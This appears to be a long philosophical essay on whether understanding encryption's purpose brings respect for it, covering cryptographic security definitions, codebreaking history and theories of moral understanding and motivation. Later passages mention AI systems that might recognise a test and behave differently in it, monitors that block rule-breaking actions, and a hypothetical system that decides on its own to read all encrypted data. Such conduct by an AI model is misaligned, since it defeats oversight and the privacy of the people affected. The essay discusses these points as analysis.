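# Whether a system that understands the purpose of encryption would respect it: understanding, value and motivation

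## What encryption is for, and what respecting it means

Encryption transforms a message so that only someone who holds the key can read it. Governments, banks, companies and individuals use it to protect letters, payments, passwords and stored files from unauthorised readers. Someone can know what encryption is for and why people want privacy, and still open another person's letter. Whether this knowledge gives them any motive to leave the letter alone is a form of an old question in moral philosophy. Researchers on artificial intelligence now ask whether a system that understood the purpose of encryption would respect it. Encryption suits this question because its purpose is plain, a single act (reading) defeats that purpose, and cryptographers have defined the protection it provides with unusual precision.

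### Keys and permission

Two correspondents, conventionally called Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key. Alice uses it to turn her message, the plaintext, into a scrambled ciphertext, and Bob uses the same key to turn the ciphertext back. The textbook *Cryptography* starts from this arrangement and notes the drawback that Alice and Bob must somehow share the key before they can write to each other. Public-key systems, which Diffie and Hellman introduced as an idea in the 1970s, avoid this difficulty by using two keys. Bob publishes one, which anybody can use to encrypt a message to him, and keeps the other, which decrypts. In both kinds of system, whoever has the decryption key must be able to recover the plaintext. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, writes this condition as D(d, E(e, x)) = x, where x is the plaintext, e the encryption key, d the decryption key, and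 E and D the encryption and decryption algorithms.

So far this describes only an operation. Several definitions of encryption in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also describe only the conversion of plaintext into ciphertext. One adds the purpose, "to prevent anyone but the intended recipient from reading that data". The good that encryption serves is generally called confidentiality, which the glossary defines as "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", including the means of protecting personal privacy.

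The word "authorized" matters. A decryption algorithm works for a reader who has the right key, and it has no way of checking whether that reader has permission. Usually the two go together, but they can come apart in both directions, and Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), gives an example of each. During Napoleon's war in Spain a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida. He had the key and no permission. Some decades later, during a war between Russia and Turkey, a coded dispatch from a military attaché reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The Minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and within a few hours the officer had the text. Here the reader had permission and no key. (Kerckhoffs tells the story to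 show how weak the ministry's cipher was. Luckily for the secret, he remarks, the clever officer was the Minister's own son.)

Respect for encryption therefore has to depend on whether the reader has permission, not on whether he has the key. The Minister's son wronged nobody when he broke a cipher. The Spaniard, whatever one thinks of his cause, read what the writers meant to keep from him without breaking anything.

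### How strong the protection is

The crudest attack on a cipher is to try every key in turn. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At ten billion guesses a second, the rate that *Fun Facts With Encryption Keys* (2022) assumes, an attacker would need about 5.4 × 10^20 years on average. Suppose that the attacker is a hundred million times faster and makes 10^18 guesses a second. Then

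3.4 × 10^38 keys ÷ 10^18 keys per second = 3.4 × 10^20 seconds,

and since a year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, the full search takes about 10^13 years, which is several hundred times the age of the universe. On average the right key turns up halfway through, and that hardly helps. *No Really, the NSA Can’t Brute Force Your Crypto* reaches a figure of similar size from the side of money: an attacker who spent 100 trillion dollars on two trillion cheap computers, each testing 100,000 keys a second, would still need some 5.4 × 10^13 years to go through them all.

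These calculations cover only guessing the key. They assume that the cipher has no flaw that offers a shortcut and that the attacker has not obtained the key some other way. *Cryptography* states that "there is nothing that can be done" about an adversary who has the key.

Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without harm. He was referring to the material part of the system, such as tables, code books and machines, rather than the key. Too many people in an army have to handle this material, and any engagement in which one of them took part might give the system away. In the principle's modern form, designers should assume that the adversary knows the whole scheme and lacks only the key. Such an adversary knows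 how the cipher works and, presumably, what the other side wants it for.

### The adversary in the definition of security

Modern cryptographers express this assumption mathematically. According to *Cryptography*, a statement of security has to specify what information the adversary starts with, what counts as a successful attack, and how much computation the adversary can use. For encryption, the standard way to do this is a game between the adversary and a challenger, who operates the scheme. The public-key version runs as follows.

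1. The challenger generates a pair of keys (e, d) and gives the adversary the public one, e.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁, and submits both.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to get b = 0 or b = 1, encrypts m_b, and returns the ciphertext.
4. The adversary guesses which message it was. Call the guess b′.

The scheme is secure if, for every efficient adversary,

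|Pr[b′ = b] − 1/2| ≤ μ(n),

where n is the security parameter (roughly, the length of the key) and μ is a negligible function. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. "Negligible" means that μ(n) eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every positive polynomial p, as 2^−n does and 1/n² does not. Goldreich's reason for so strict a notion is that a rare success should stay rare even if the adversary tries again as often as is feasible.

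A coin toss wins this game half the time, so the definition allows the adversary almost no advantage over guessing. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, instead set up such games as two experiments in which only the challenger's part changes. Let p₀ be the probability that the adversary answers 1 when the challenger has encrypted m₀, and p₁ the probability that it does so when the challenger has encrypted m₁. The adversary then wins the single game with probability ½(1 − p₀) + ½p₁, which equals ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀). Beating one half by a negligible amount is therefore equivalent to telling the two experiments apart by a negligible amount, and Goldreich uses the gap between them, |p₁ − p₀|, in his own definition.

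The adversary gets to pick the messages because a real enemy may already know what the possible messages are. Suppose a general's order can only be "attack" or "retreat", and the enemy knows this. A cipher that merely made it hard to recover an unknown text would not be enough, because a single bit of information would reveal the order. If the cipher meets the game definition, an enemy who has the ciphertext and knows both candidates still cannot tell which one the general sent. Goldwasser and Micali, who introduced the definition in the 1980s, also gave an equivalent one, semantic security, under which the ciphertext gives an efficient reader almost no help in working out anything about the plaintext. Public-key encryption therefore has to use randomness. If the same message always produced the same ciphertext, the adversary could encrypt both candidates with the public key, compare the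 results with the ciphertext it had received, and win every time.

The definition limits the adversary's resources but does not mention its motives. The phrase "for every efficient adversary" covers a spy, a bored teenager, a worried parent and a program with no motives. *Cryptography* uses the term "adversarial goal" to mean what the adversary is trying to find out (the key, the message or a single bit), not why. Goldreich makes no assumptions about the adversary's strategy either, because the adversary acts after the designer has finished and will look for whatever the designer did not foresee. He thinks only assumptions about the adversary's computational ability are justified.

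Cryptographers thus already assume that some readers will understand encryption and not respect it. They assume this as a precaution, so it doesn't show whether understanding the purpose of encryption leads to respecting it. Perhaps most of those who understand that purpose do respect it, but cryptographers don't need to find out because they don't rely on it.

### Barrier and notice

Encryption can act as a barrier that makes content infeasible to read, and as a notice that only signals that the content is not meant to be read. It ordinarily does both, so the two functions can be seen separately only in unusual cases.

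Suppose a file encrypted with a 128-bit key is in the same folder as a text file containing the key. Guessing the key would still take about 10^13 years, but anyone who opens the text file can decrypt the other file in moments. The encryption is now a very weak barrier, but it still works as a notice because anyone who finds the folder can see that somebody encrypted the file.

There is a practical reason to publish encrypted data together with its key. Researchers measure the abilities of language models with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions, and developers train those models on text collected from the internet by programs called crawlers. If the questions get into the training text, the test no longer measures much. In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) therefore advise researchers to encrypt their test data and publish it with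 the key, for instance as a password-protected archive, under a licence that forbids others to distribute an unencrypted version. They explicitly assume "sincere actors", developers who want clean tests as much as the testers do, and leave defences against cheats to others. *BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of AI benchmarks, also recommends this practice.

Jacovi and colleagues also warn that ordinary compression without a password is not enough, because some crawlers unpack compressed files automatically. A password stops these crawlers even when it is displayed openly, since they do not look for it. The password-protected test set is therefore a low barrier to a simple crawler, but only a notice to a person or system that can find the password and enter it. The more capable the reader, the fewer barriers it faces, and the more the file's protection depends on how the reader responds to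 the notice.

Encryption also becomes a weaker barrier with time. In 1977 *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with the new RSA public-key system and predicted in the headline that the cipher would take millions of years to break. It took seventeen years. *Cryptography* attributes the failed forecast to faster computers, better methods of factoring and the internet, which let many machines share the work. More fundamentally, nearly all of encryption's guarantees rest on the assumption that certain computations are hard, which, as Goldreich stresses, nobody has proved. If somebody encrypted a letter decades ago with a cipher that is now weak, the encryption is no longer an effective barrier, but it still gives notice of the writer's wish for privacy, which the cipher's weakness does not change.

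Understanding that a message is meant to be private does not determine how a reader responds to it. Someone who finds a sealed letter can infer that its contents are private, and therefore that they may be worth having. Secrecy can also arouse suspicion. Kerckhoffs recalls that when the Earl of Somerset was tried for poisoning, Francis Bacon raised the earl's habit of writing to his friends in cipher as a serious point against him.

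### Respect, and what resembles it

Respecting encryption here means leaving protected content unread because it is protected, even when one could read it and would gain by doing so. Someone may leave a file alone for other reasons, and an observer could easily mistake those reasons for respect. Suppose a clerk preparing a bid for a contract finds a rival's sealed offer on a shared drive, and the figures in it would help her win.

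If the key is nowhere to be found, she leaves the offer unread whatever her attitude. This is inability, and the way to rule it out is to put the key beside the file. Suppose then that the key is there, but that the drive records who opens what, and she knows it. She may hold back only because she would be found out. To rule out fear of detection one has to switch the record off and make sure that she knows this too. Finally, her manager may have told her not to open that file. A clerk who merely does as she is told will open it once the manager withdraws the order. The manager's silence changes nothing about permission, because the offer belongs to the rival. (Had the rival agreed, there would be nothing left to respect.)

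| Why the clerk holds back | No key | Key, a record, no order | Key, no record, an order | Key, no record, no order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | unread | reads | reads | reads |
| Fear of detection | unread | unread | reads | reads |
| Obedience | unread | reads | unread | reads |
| Respect | unread | unread | unread | unread |

Only the last column separates respect from all the others, and most situations in working life do not resemble it. Even there, the inference can fail. If the clerk suspects that the record is still running, or that someone planted the file to test her, fear will produce the same conduct as respect. She may also have no use for the figures, which is why the definition requires that the reader would gain by reading. The inference depends on what she believes about the situation, and an observer cannot always control that.

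### The question

Suppose an agent, human or artificial, is in the situation described in the last column. It has an encrypted file and the key, it would gain something by reading the file, no record would be kept, and it has no orders about the file. If the agent understands what encryption is for, does that understanding entail respect for it, make respect likely, or neither?

The strongest answer is that understanding the purpose of encryption entails respecting it, so an agent who understands the purpose but lacks the respect is impossible, in the way that a married bachelor is. The second answer is that agents who understand the purpose respect encryption more often than otherwise similar agents who do not. The third is that understanding does not make respect more likely, and that respect, where it exists, comes from somewhere else. Understanding could even make respect less likely,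 for example by helping a thief choose which files to open first. None of the three answers decides whether a good agent ought sometimes to open an encrypted file.

The answers require different evidence. A single clear case of understanding without respect refutes entailment but not the second answer. Testing the second answer requires comparing many agents, and these comparisons can easily mislead, because agents who understand more usually also differ in their upbringing or training. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent could combine almost any degree of intelligence with almost any ultimate aim, likewise challenges something like entailment and implies little about how often each combination occurs.

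Kerckhoffs again provides an apparent counterexample to the claim that understanding the purpose of encryption entails respecting it. Henri IV of France liked to use a cipher for his private correspondence. He also ordered the interception of enciphered letters from members of the Catholic League to the Spanish government. The mathematician Viète found the key on his orders, and for nearly two years the king could follow his enemies' plans. It is hard to argue that Henri did not know what ciphers are for, since he used one to keep his own letters private.

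A defender of entailment could still reply that Henri knew what ciphers do for people but never really grasped why his enemies' privacy mattered, so his understanding was incomplete. This reply keeps the full claim, but only if "understand" means more than knowing how a cipher works and what people use it for. The defender could instead reply that Henri did grasp why it mattered and felt some reluctance, which the needs of the war outweighed. That would mean giving up entailment as stated, because someone who reads a letter despite feeling reluctant has not respected its encryption. It would leave the weaker claim that understanding always brings some motive, however small, to leave the letter alone.

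## Kinds of understanding: how a thing works, what it is for, why it matters

If Henri IV did not fully understand encryption, there must be something about it that he could miss while using it for his own letters. A person can understand encryption in at least four ways:

1. Operating it. She can encrypt a message, and decrypt one if she has the key.
2. Explaining its function. She can say how it works and what people use it for, and predict when they will use it.
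3. Explaining why confidentiality matters to people. She can say what they stand to lose if the wrong person reads their messages.
4. Treating this as a reason. When she decides whether to open a message, the owner's wish for privacy counts, in her own deliberation, against opening it.

Functional understanding includes both operation and function. Each item on the list usually builds on those above it, but not always. For example, a child who has learnt never to open other people's letters treats privacy as a reason not to open them, but may not know what anyone could lose if they were opened.

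A codebreaker who reads diplomatic traffic for a foreign ministry needs to know much more than how to operate the cipher. To find the key, she has to know how people use ciphers. At Bletchley Park, the British centre that attacked German ciphers in the Second World War, codebreakers often began by guessing what a message said, since a weather station, for example, sends much the same report every morning. She also has to know why the secrecy matters. No office can attack every message, so she must judge which ones the senders most want to keep secret. She must also know what would alarm the senders, because they will change the cipher if they learn that she is reading it. The British sent reconnaissance aircraft over convoys they had already located from decrypts, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found them.

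Her job doesn't require her to treat the senders' wish for privacy as a reason against reading, and if anything, doing so would get in the way. She may still see it as a reason, though, and read the messages because something else outweighs it, as with Henri IV. In 1929 Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, withdrew his department's money from the government's codebreaking bureau because, as his memoirs put it, gentlemen do not read each other's mail. As Secretary of War in the 1940s, he relied on decrypted Japanese messages. It seems more natural to say that the war outweighed his old scruple than that he had stopped understanding it.

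A blackmailer is a clearer case. She must know how much exposure would hurt her victim, because her price depends on it, but she considers his distress only as a measure of what he will pay. She has a psychological understanding of why confidentiality matters to people, in that she can report what they fear and why. It is less clear whether she has evaluative understanding, which means grasping that what the victim would lose is a reason not to read his letters. She may grasp this reason and give it no weight, or giving it no weight may mean that she has not grasped it.

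### Outside and inside a practice

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a stranger watching a road junction to show what one can miss by recording behaviour alone. If the stranger watches for long enough, he will find that cars nearly always stop when the light turns red. He can then reliably predict when cars will stop by treating the light as a sign, much as dark clouds are a sign of rain. Hart called this the external point of view. The drivers take the internal point of view, which means they accept the rule as a standard for their own and others' conduct. For them the red light is a reason to stop, and they criticise those who don't.

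Hart also allowed for a better-informed outsider, who reports that the drivers accept the rule and describes how it looks to them, without accepting it himself. The blackmailer is this kind of outsider to the norm of confidentiality. People who live under a rule can also take the external point of view, if they reject the rule and attend to it only because breaking it may bring punishment. An example is a clerk who leaves a rival's sealed offer alone only for fear of the access record. Hart also held that people can accept a rule for reasons that aren't moral, such as habit, long-term interest or a wish to do as others do. Somebody may therefore take the internal point of view on confidentiality without caring much about the people it protects.

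Hart's outsider can at least state the rule he does not accept, but many moral terms follow no rule that anyone could state. Bernard Williams considered such terms in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He called concepts such as treachery and courage "thick" because they describe and evaluate at once. Suppose an anthropologist wants to predict when a community will apply another thick concept, betrayal. A list of outward behaviours won't help, because passing a friend's letter to a third person may be a betrayal in one case and a kindness in another. He has to grasp, in imagination, what the members care about when they use the word. Williams thought a sensitive observer could do this, and so learn to anticipate the community's usage, without sharing its values. Such an observer can report that the community counts an act as a betrayal without condemning it in those terms himself.

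John McDowell is the usual opponent here, though he and Williams disagree less than it seems. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), he argued that nobody could learn to apply such a term to new cases from a value-free description of the things it covers, since those things may have nothing in common except in light of the community's concern. The learner must try to make sense of that concern. But McDowell, like Williams, thought a learner could make sense of it without sharing it.

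His stronger claim concerns the virtuous person. In "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978) he argued that someone who saw a situation exactly as a kind person sees it would see reason to do the kind thing, and would need no separate desire to move her. Anyone who remains unmoved does not quite share that view of the situation. He also held that opposing considerations have no pull on a fully virtuous person. A clerk of perfect integrity would not weigh her rival's figures against his privacy, because the figures would not tempt her at all. *Idealization in Moral Understanding* (Waggoner 2025) cites the common objection that virtue can require giving something up and that a wise person recognises the loss. If the critics are right, a clerk can respect the seal and still regret losing the contract.

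If outsiders misapplied "betrayal" in hard cases more often than insiders did, that would be a sign that the unmoved person's understanding really is deficient. But if an outsider applied the word just as insiders do in every case, McDowell would have to locate the deficit somewhere other than in her use of the word, and the only remaining sign of it would be that she isn't moved. The claim that full understanding brings a motive would then start to look like a decision about what to call "full".

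### The dispute over moral understanding

The more recent literature on moral understanding grew largely out of a puzzle about testimony. We take a stranger's word for the time of a train, yet it seems odd to take his word for what is right. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) surveys explanations for this, including that we should try to gain and use moral understanding instead of deferring. If a reliable friend tells the clerk that opening the offer would be wrong, she may come to know that it is wrong but still be unable to say why, or to recognise the next case by herself.

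Hills therefore identifies understanding with a set of abilities. Someone who understands why it is wrong to open the offer can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and find the reasons from the conclusion, both in this case and in similar ones. None of these abilities is a feeling or a desire. More recently, Hills (2024), in *Is moral understanding a kind of moral vision?*, has found promise in the idea that moral understanding is a kind of perception.

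Such abilities may be nothing more than knowledge. Riaz examines one argument that they are something more, which concerns luck. Suppose you read a book whose author got the facts about Stalin's killings right by chance. It is doubtful that you know from this book that Stalin was evil, yet Hills is inclined to say that you can understand why he was. Paulina Sliwa disagrees, and holds that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. She thinks the emphasis on explanations is too narrow and leaves out what people learn from their own experience. A man whose relative once read his letters aloud at dinner may recognise a violation of privacy at once but have very little to say about why it is one.

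Though the two accounts differ, the blackmailer can meet both, because neither requires her to care about doing wrong. She may be excellent at explaining why it is wrong to read other people's letters and perfectly reliable at judging which acts are wrong.

Dishaw (2024) argues in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that someone like her does lack understanding, though not the kind most recent writers have in mind. His example is a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raise the price. The manager sees that this would be wrong and can say why: he could not justify it to the people who could no longer afford the medicine. But he asks himself why he has to justify it, and concludes that he should do whatever makes the most money. According to Dishaw, the manager understands why the act is wrong but not how its wrongness bears on what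 he should do.

Dishaw argues that the manager has a fault in his thinking as well as in his motives. The natural objection is that he understands well enough and just doesn't care. Dishaw answers by comparing him with a second manager, who infers from the wrongness of the plan that he should not carry it out, but carries it out anyway because the money is too tempting. Only the second manager's motivation is at fault. The first manager's thinking is different, because he never draws the inference and ends up with a different belief about what he should do.

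A subtler reply is that the first manager cannot understand why the plan is wrong if he doesn't know what wrongness is, and that anyone who knows what it is knows that it gives people reasons. Dishaw considers this too strict. Suppose Zoe became an ophthalmologist because the work pays well and helps people. If Alice knows this but doesn't know that ophthalmologists are doctors, she can still understand why Zoe chose the job. Her ignorance would spoil the explanation only if Zoe had wanted the prestige of being a doctor. Similarly, the manager's ignorance that wrongness gives people reasons would matter to his explanation only if the plan were wrong *because* its wrongness gives him a reason against it, and that would reverse the order of explanation.

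Dishaw suggests, without fully defining this kind of understanding, that an agent understands how a consideration bears on what to do only if the consideration is true and she is aware of it, regards it as important, and is disposed to use it correctly when she deliberates. She can meet these conditions and still reach the wrong verdict. Dishaw describes a journalist, about to leave for a war zone, who decides after careful thought to lie to her parents about where she is going. Even if she ought to have told them the truth, she understood a good deal, because she gave weight to the right things: the lie and the sleepless nights the truth would cause them. Similarly, someone who opens a sealed letter because they mistakenly believe an emergency justifies it may have a fair understanding of privacy.

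On this account, understanding includes the fourth item on the list, treating the purpose as a reason for oneself, but it does not include motivation. A clerk who opens the offer because she thinks that only the contract counts has failed to understand something, whereas a clerk who concludes that she should leave it alone and then opens it anyway need not have. Motivational internalists would add that the second clerk, if she is sincere, must at least have been reluctant. The account also depends on a premise that the example cannot prove, that wrongness gives everyone a reason, whatever they want. For Dishaw, a defining feature of morality is that people and their interests give strong reasons to all moral agents. Someone who believes that all of an agent's reasons come from the agent's own aims will answer that the hedge fund manager has made no mistake.

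Other philosophers hold that moral understanding itself includes feeling or motivation. In a passage that Waggoner quotes, Laura Callahan requires that one "be moved to action or feel the import of explanations", as well as appreciate intellectually how the reasons support the verdict. Nathan Howard argues that someone can know that a fact is a moral reason without being in a position to act for that reason, and that what they lack is partly non-cognitive, something like desire. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* defends a similar position, that a sentimentalist account of understanding has advantages over a rationalist one and can even ground it. These views have some intuitive support. Understanding why magnets stick to a refrigerator is purely intellectual, but if someone recited the reasons why slavery is wrong in the tone they would use to explain magnets, most people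 would think they had missed something. One can accept that feeling has a role in understanding without accepting a whole sentimentalist theory of morality. As the encyclopedia entry *Moral Sentimentalism* points out, the view that feeling is central to moral justification or understanding is logically independent of other sentimentalist views, including those about what moral judgements are.

### What it costs to close the gap by definition

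The accounts lead to different conclusions about a blackmailer who can explain perfectly why it is wrong to read her victim's letters but doesn't count this as a reason not to read them.

| Account | What moral understanding includes | Does the blackmailer understand? | What understanding guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hills | Abilities to explain and to draw conclusions | Yes | No motive |
| Sliwa | Ability to know right from wrong | Yes, if her verdicts amount to knowledge | No motive |
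| Dishaw | Also a grasp of how reasons bear on what to do | Only in part | Giving the reason weight in deliberation |
| Howard, Callahan | Also feeling or motivation | No | Some feeling or motive |

Only the last row supports the defender of entailment, and only because it defines understanding to include being moved. On that definition, we can no longer find out whether someone understands something by asking her to explain it. An examiner would have to find out whether the blackmailer cared about privacy before concluding that she understood it, and so could not use her understanding to predict that she would care. No definition can settle the original question, which becomes whether an agent with all the explanatory abilities thereby acquires, or tends to acquire, the feeling or the motive. Howard himself grants that if "understanding" can only refer to something cognitive, it is a poor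 name for the state he has in mind.

The guarantee is also weak. Callahan's condition contains an "or", so a person might satisfy it by feeling the import of the reasons and doing nothing. And a person with a motive to leave a letter alone may act on a stronger one.

If Waggoner is right, the pull toward the right action may be outweighed more often as understanding deepens. Her example is a couple deciding whether to invite the wife's elderly mother to live with them. The husband, Joe, sees one main reason for it, his mother-in-law's welfare, and one main reason against, the strain on the marriage. Sue, the wife, also sees how it would affect the children and her social life. Waggoner stipulates that the invitation is right, all things considered. Sue has the deeper understanding and can answer a sceptical friend much better than Joe can. But if understanding a reason involves feeling its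 pull, she feels more pulls in the wrong direction and will find it harder to do what she knows is right. Waggoner also cites studies in which people who regretted an action became less likely to repeat it, and infers that someone who keenly feels the reasons against a right action may avoid it the next time.

No experiment has tested this for depth of moral understanding itself, so the argument rests on plausible psychology. It applies easily to encrypted files. Someone with a shallow grasp of privacy may think only that the file is none of her business, while someone with a deep grasp also knows that it might hide evidence of a fraud or a plan to hurt somebody. If understanding motivates people at all, it gives the second person reasons both to leave the file alone and to open it.

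Hills takes a middle position on motivation. She treats moral understanding as purely cognitive, but adds that it and the moral emotions "entwine and develop in combination", each strengthening the other. This causal claim does not imply that everyone who understands why privacy matters will respect it, but it supports the more modest view that they are more likely to. The claim is about creatures that already have moral emotions, and whether anything similar happens in a system that may have none is an open question.

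### Competence without comprehension

A sceptic about machines may object that these distinctions are premature, because a language model doesn't understand encryption in any sense. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the phrase "competence without comprehension" for skilled performance by something that doesn't grasp what it is doing, and Iashvili (2024), in *Beyond Competence*, applies it to every current AI system. A pocket calculator is extremely good at arithmetic but understands no mathematics. A chess program beats almost anyone but has no idea that chess is a game, or that people can mind losing. Iashvili argues that language models are the same, only more versatile, and that a well-written answer tempts us to suppose there is somebody behind it.

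Iashvili's main evidence is an answer from Google's Gemini. Asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender a celebrity to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, the model replied that misgendering is never acceptable. Iashvili concludes that it could not recognise that two principles conflicted. That describes the answer fairly, but one rigid reply from an early model is weak evidence for a claim about all such systems. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes frontier models that pick out the morally relevant features of unfamiliar cases and apply general commitments to them, and that do so more consistently than typical human subjects when the wording changes. It also cites research in which people rated the models' moral reasoning at or above the human level where the relevant features were clear, and below it where they were not.

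The chess comparison is also weaker than it looks. The chess program contains no information about bitterness, whereas a language model can explain at length why a player might be bitter and why confidentiality matters, for example to a patient who does not want her employer to read her medical file. A sceptic can still say that the explanation is mere imitation, but he then needs a test of comprehension other than performance. Such a test could look inside the model. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar list, among the replies to the sceptic, Beckmann and Queloz's argument that recent findings about the internal workings of language models do not fit the view that they merely imitate linguistic patterns, but they note that there are equally many critical responses.

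If models do not understand encryption, they are not evidence for or against the claim that understanding brings respect. But a system that only behaves as if it knew which files people most want to protect could still choose which ones to open as shrewdly as the codebreaker does.

Iashvili concludes from his diagnosis that a system that did comprehend would be safer, because it would have to reason with itself before misbehaving and might talk itself out of it. He concedes that humans who comprehend still misbehave and that such a system might too. The hedge fund manager also reasons lucidly with himself, but he talks himself into raising the price. Self-questioning restrains an agent only if the agent already gives some weight to the considerations that come up, and comprehension may or may not include giving them that weight.

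Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes instead between moral conformity and an ethics of the system's own. A system merely conforms if its good behaviour reflects rules or training imposed by people. To have its own ethics, it must derive the principles it should live by, intend to do what is right by them, and revise them when it finds them inconsistent. Lu denies that current language models meet even the first condition, since they produce moral sentences by predicting the next word. This is hard to reconcile with his insistence that a system's capacities matter and not the process behind them. His second condition requires motivation, but only to follow whatever principles the system has derived. A system with its own ethics might therefore conclude that secrecy does more harm than good, and read everything people had encrypted.

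### Understanding a principle and acting from it

The American political philosopher John Rawls distinguished understanding from motive in his account of what citizens need to cooperate on fair terms. His "first moral power" is the capacity to understand the principles of justice, to apply them, and "normally to be moved by an effective desire to act from" them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar examine each of the three parts to ask whether a system without conscious experience could have this power. Understanding, in Rawls's sense, is fairly undemanding and means knowing the principles and the general beliefs that justify them. Applying them means judging, for example, whether a proposed policy would violate some group's basic liberties. An examiner could test a system for both. The third part is the desire to act from the principles, which Rawls would hardly have needed to list if he had thought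 it came with the other two.

Acting *from* a principle requires more than acting in accordance with it. Rawls wanted to exclude citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them and will defect when the balance of power shifts. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that such citizens fail for Rawls's purposes because their compliance is fragile, not because they lack warm feeling. They therefore propose a test in which an agent acts from a principle if it keeps to it across the full range of circumstances, including those in which it would benefit from breaking it. A system could be easier to test this way than a person, since researchers can run the same system through many variations of a case, for example by changing whether its own interests are on the winning or losing side. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar admit that a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently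 in it, and they do not believe that present systems have the first moral power.

For encryption, this means checking whether the clerk leaves the file unread in all her situations. But respect also requires that the agent leave the file unread because it is protected, and consistent conduct does not quite establish that. Among the mechanisms that could make a system's commitment robust, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar include software that monitors the system and blocks any action that would break the rules. If a model tries to open every encrypted file it finds and a monitor stops it each time, the files stay unread in every circumstance, but the model has shown no respect for them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could reply that the monitor is part of the agent, since the systems they have in mind include the software around the model. One would still want to know whether the file's privacy is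 any part of the reason the whole system leaves it alone. They suggest that researchers might eventually answer this by examining a model's internal representations to see which considerations actually motivate it.

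## Moral judgement and motivation

Suppose the clerk who has found her rival's sealed offer understands why people seal their bids and also concludes that it would be wrong to open this one. Does that conclusion give her a motive to leave the offer closed, or could she reach it sincerely and not care? Philosophers have disagreed about this since Plato. More recently, psychologists have studied people who seem to know right from wrong and behave badly anyway, and some philosophers have hoped that evidence from these people would settle the question.

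### Plato and Hume

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody willingly does what he thinks is worse. Most people say that a man often knows an act is bad and does it anyway because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates gets them to admit that they call a pleasure bad only when it leads to greater pain or deprives them of greater pleasure. The man who gives in has therefore accepted a large evil in exchange for a small good, and Socrates sees no explanation except that he measured them wrongly. Pleasures close at hand look bigger than distant ones, as nearby objects do. Socrates concludes that this supposed weakness is ignorance, and that someone who could measure properly would always choose the better course.

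If Socrates is right, a clerk who opens the offer has made a mistake of this kind. The contract looks large because she could have it this week, and the damage to her reputation looks small because it is years away. But the argument is about what is better for *her*, and it motivates her only because she already wants her own good. Her rival's privacy counts only if violating it is bad for her too, and Plato had to argue for that separately, in other dialogues.

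As the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie read Plato's *Republic*, the philosopher-kings can hold unchecked power because anyone who knows the Good will pursue it, whatever else he wants. Mackie thought that objective values would have to motivate us in this way, that nothing in the world does, and that all ordinary moral claims are therefore false. Few philosophers have accepted this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that grasping what morality requires would give a person an overriding motive to do it.

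David Hume, in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), denied that reason can move us at all by itself. Morals, he observed, do influence what people feel and do. Since reason alone never could, moral rules cannot be conclusions of reason. The modern version of his argument runs:

1. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges an act right has some motive to do it.
2. Beliefs alone neither motivate nor produce anything that motivates.
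3. So moral judgements are not beliefs.

Philosophers call the first line motivational internalism and the second the Humean theory of motivation. Since the conclusion follows, those who think that moral judgements are beliefs usually reject one of the two lines. (Michael Smith, whose work dominates the recent debate, accepts refined versions of both and tries to show that moral judgements can be beliefs anyway.)

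### Whether a belief needs a desire

According to the Humean theory, every motive requires both a belief and a desire. The clerk's belief that the file contains her rival's price motivates her to open it only if she wants to win, and her belief that opening it would hurt him deters her only if she minds hurting him.

The most sophisticated argument for the theory concerns direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so it should give way when the facts are against it. A desire is supposed to make the world fit it, so the clerk's desire for the contract isn't mistaken just because she doesn't have it. A single state that both represented the world and moved her to change it would have to both give way to contrary facts and persist despite them. Margaret Little replied that the two directions could apply to different propositions. A virtuous clerk could be in a single state that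 is belief-like towards "his privacy ought to be protected" and desire-like towards "his privacy is protected". This is coherent, though Humeans can still ask why the belief-like half could never occur alone.

Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon all reject the Humean theory. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel argued that a person who sees that she will need something in the future can be moved by that thought alone to provide for it now. She does then want to provide for it, but her desire results from seeing the reason. He held that the interests of other people can move us in the same way. McDowell held that a virtuous person needs no separate desire in order to act kindly. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argued that much of what we call desire consists in taking something to be a reason. On any of these views, someone who remains unmoved has failed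 to see or appreciate something.

Examples haven't settled the dispute, because each side can redescribe the other's. Two people may believe they have a duty to give to famine relief, but only one gives. Humeans infer that the two have different desires. Their opponents answer that the two must differ in some other belief, or that a stronger motive outweighed the second person's motive to give. Russ Shafer-Landau describes a woman who enrols in law school because she wrongly believes she wants to be a lawyer, and he takes this to show that the belief alone moved her. A Humean will reply that another desire moved her, such as a desire to please her parents.

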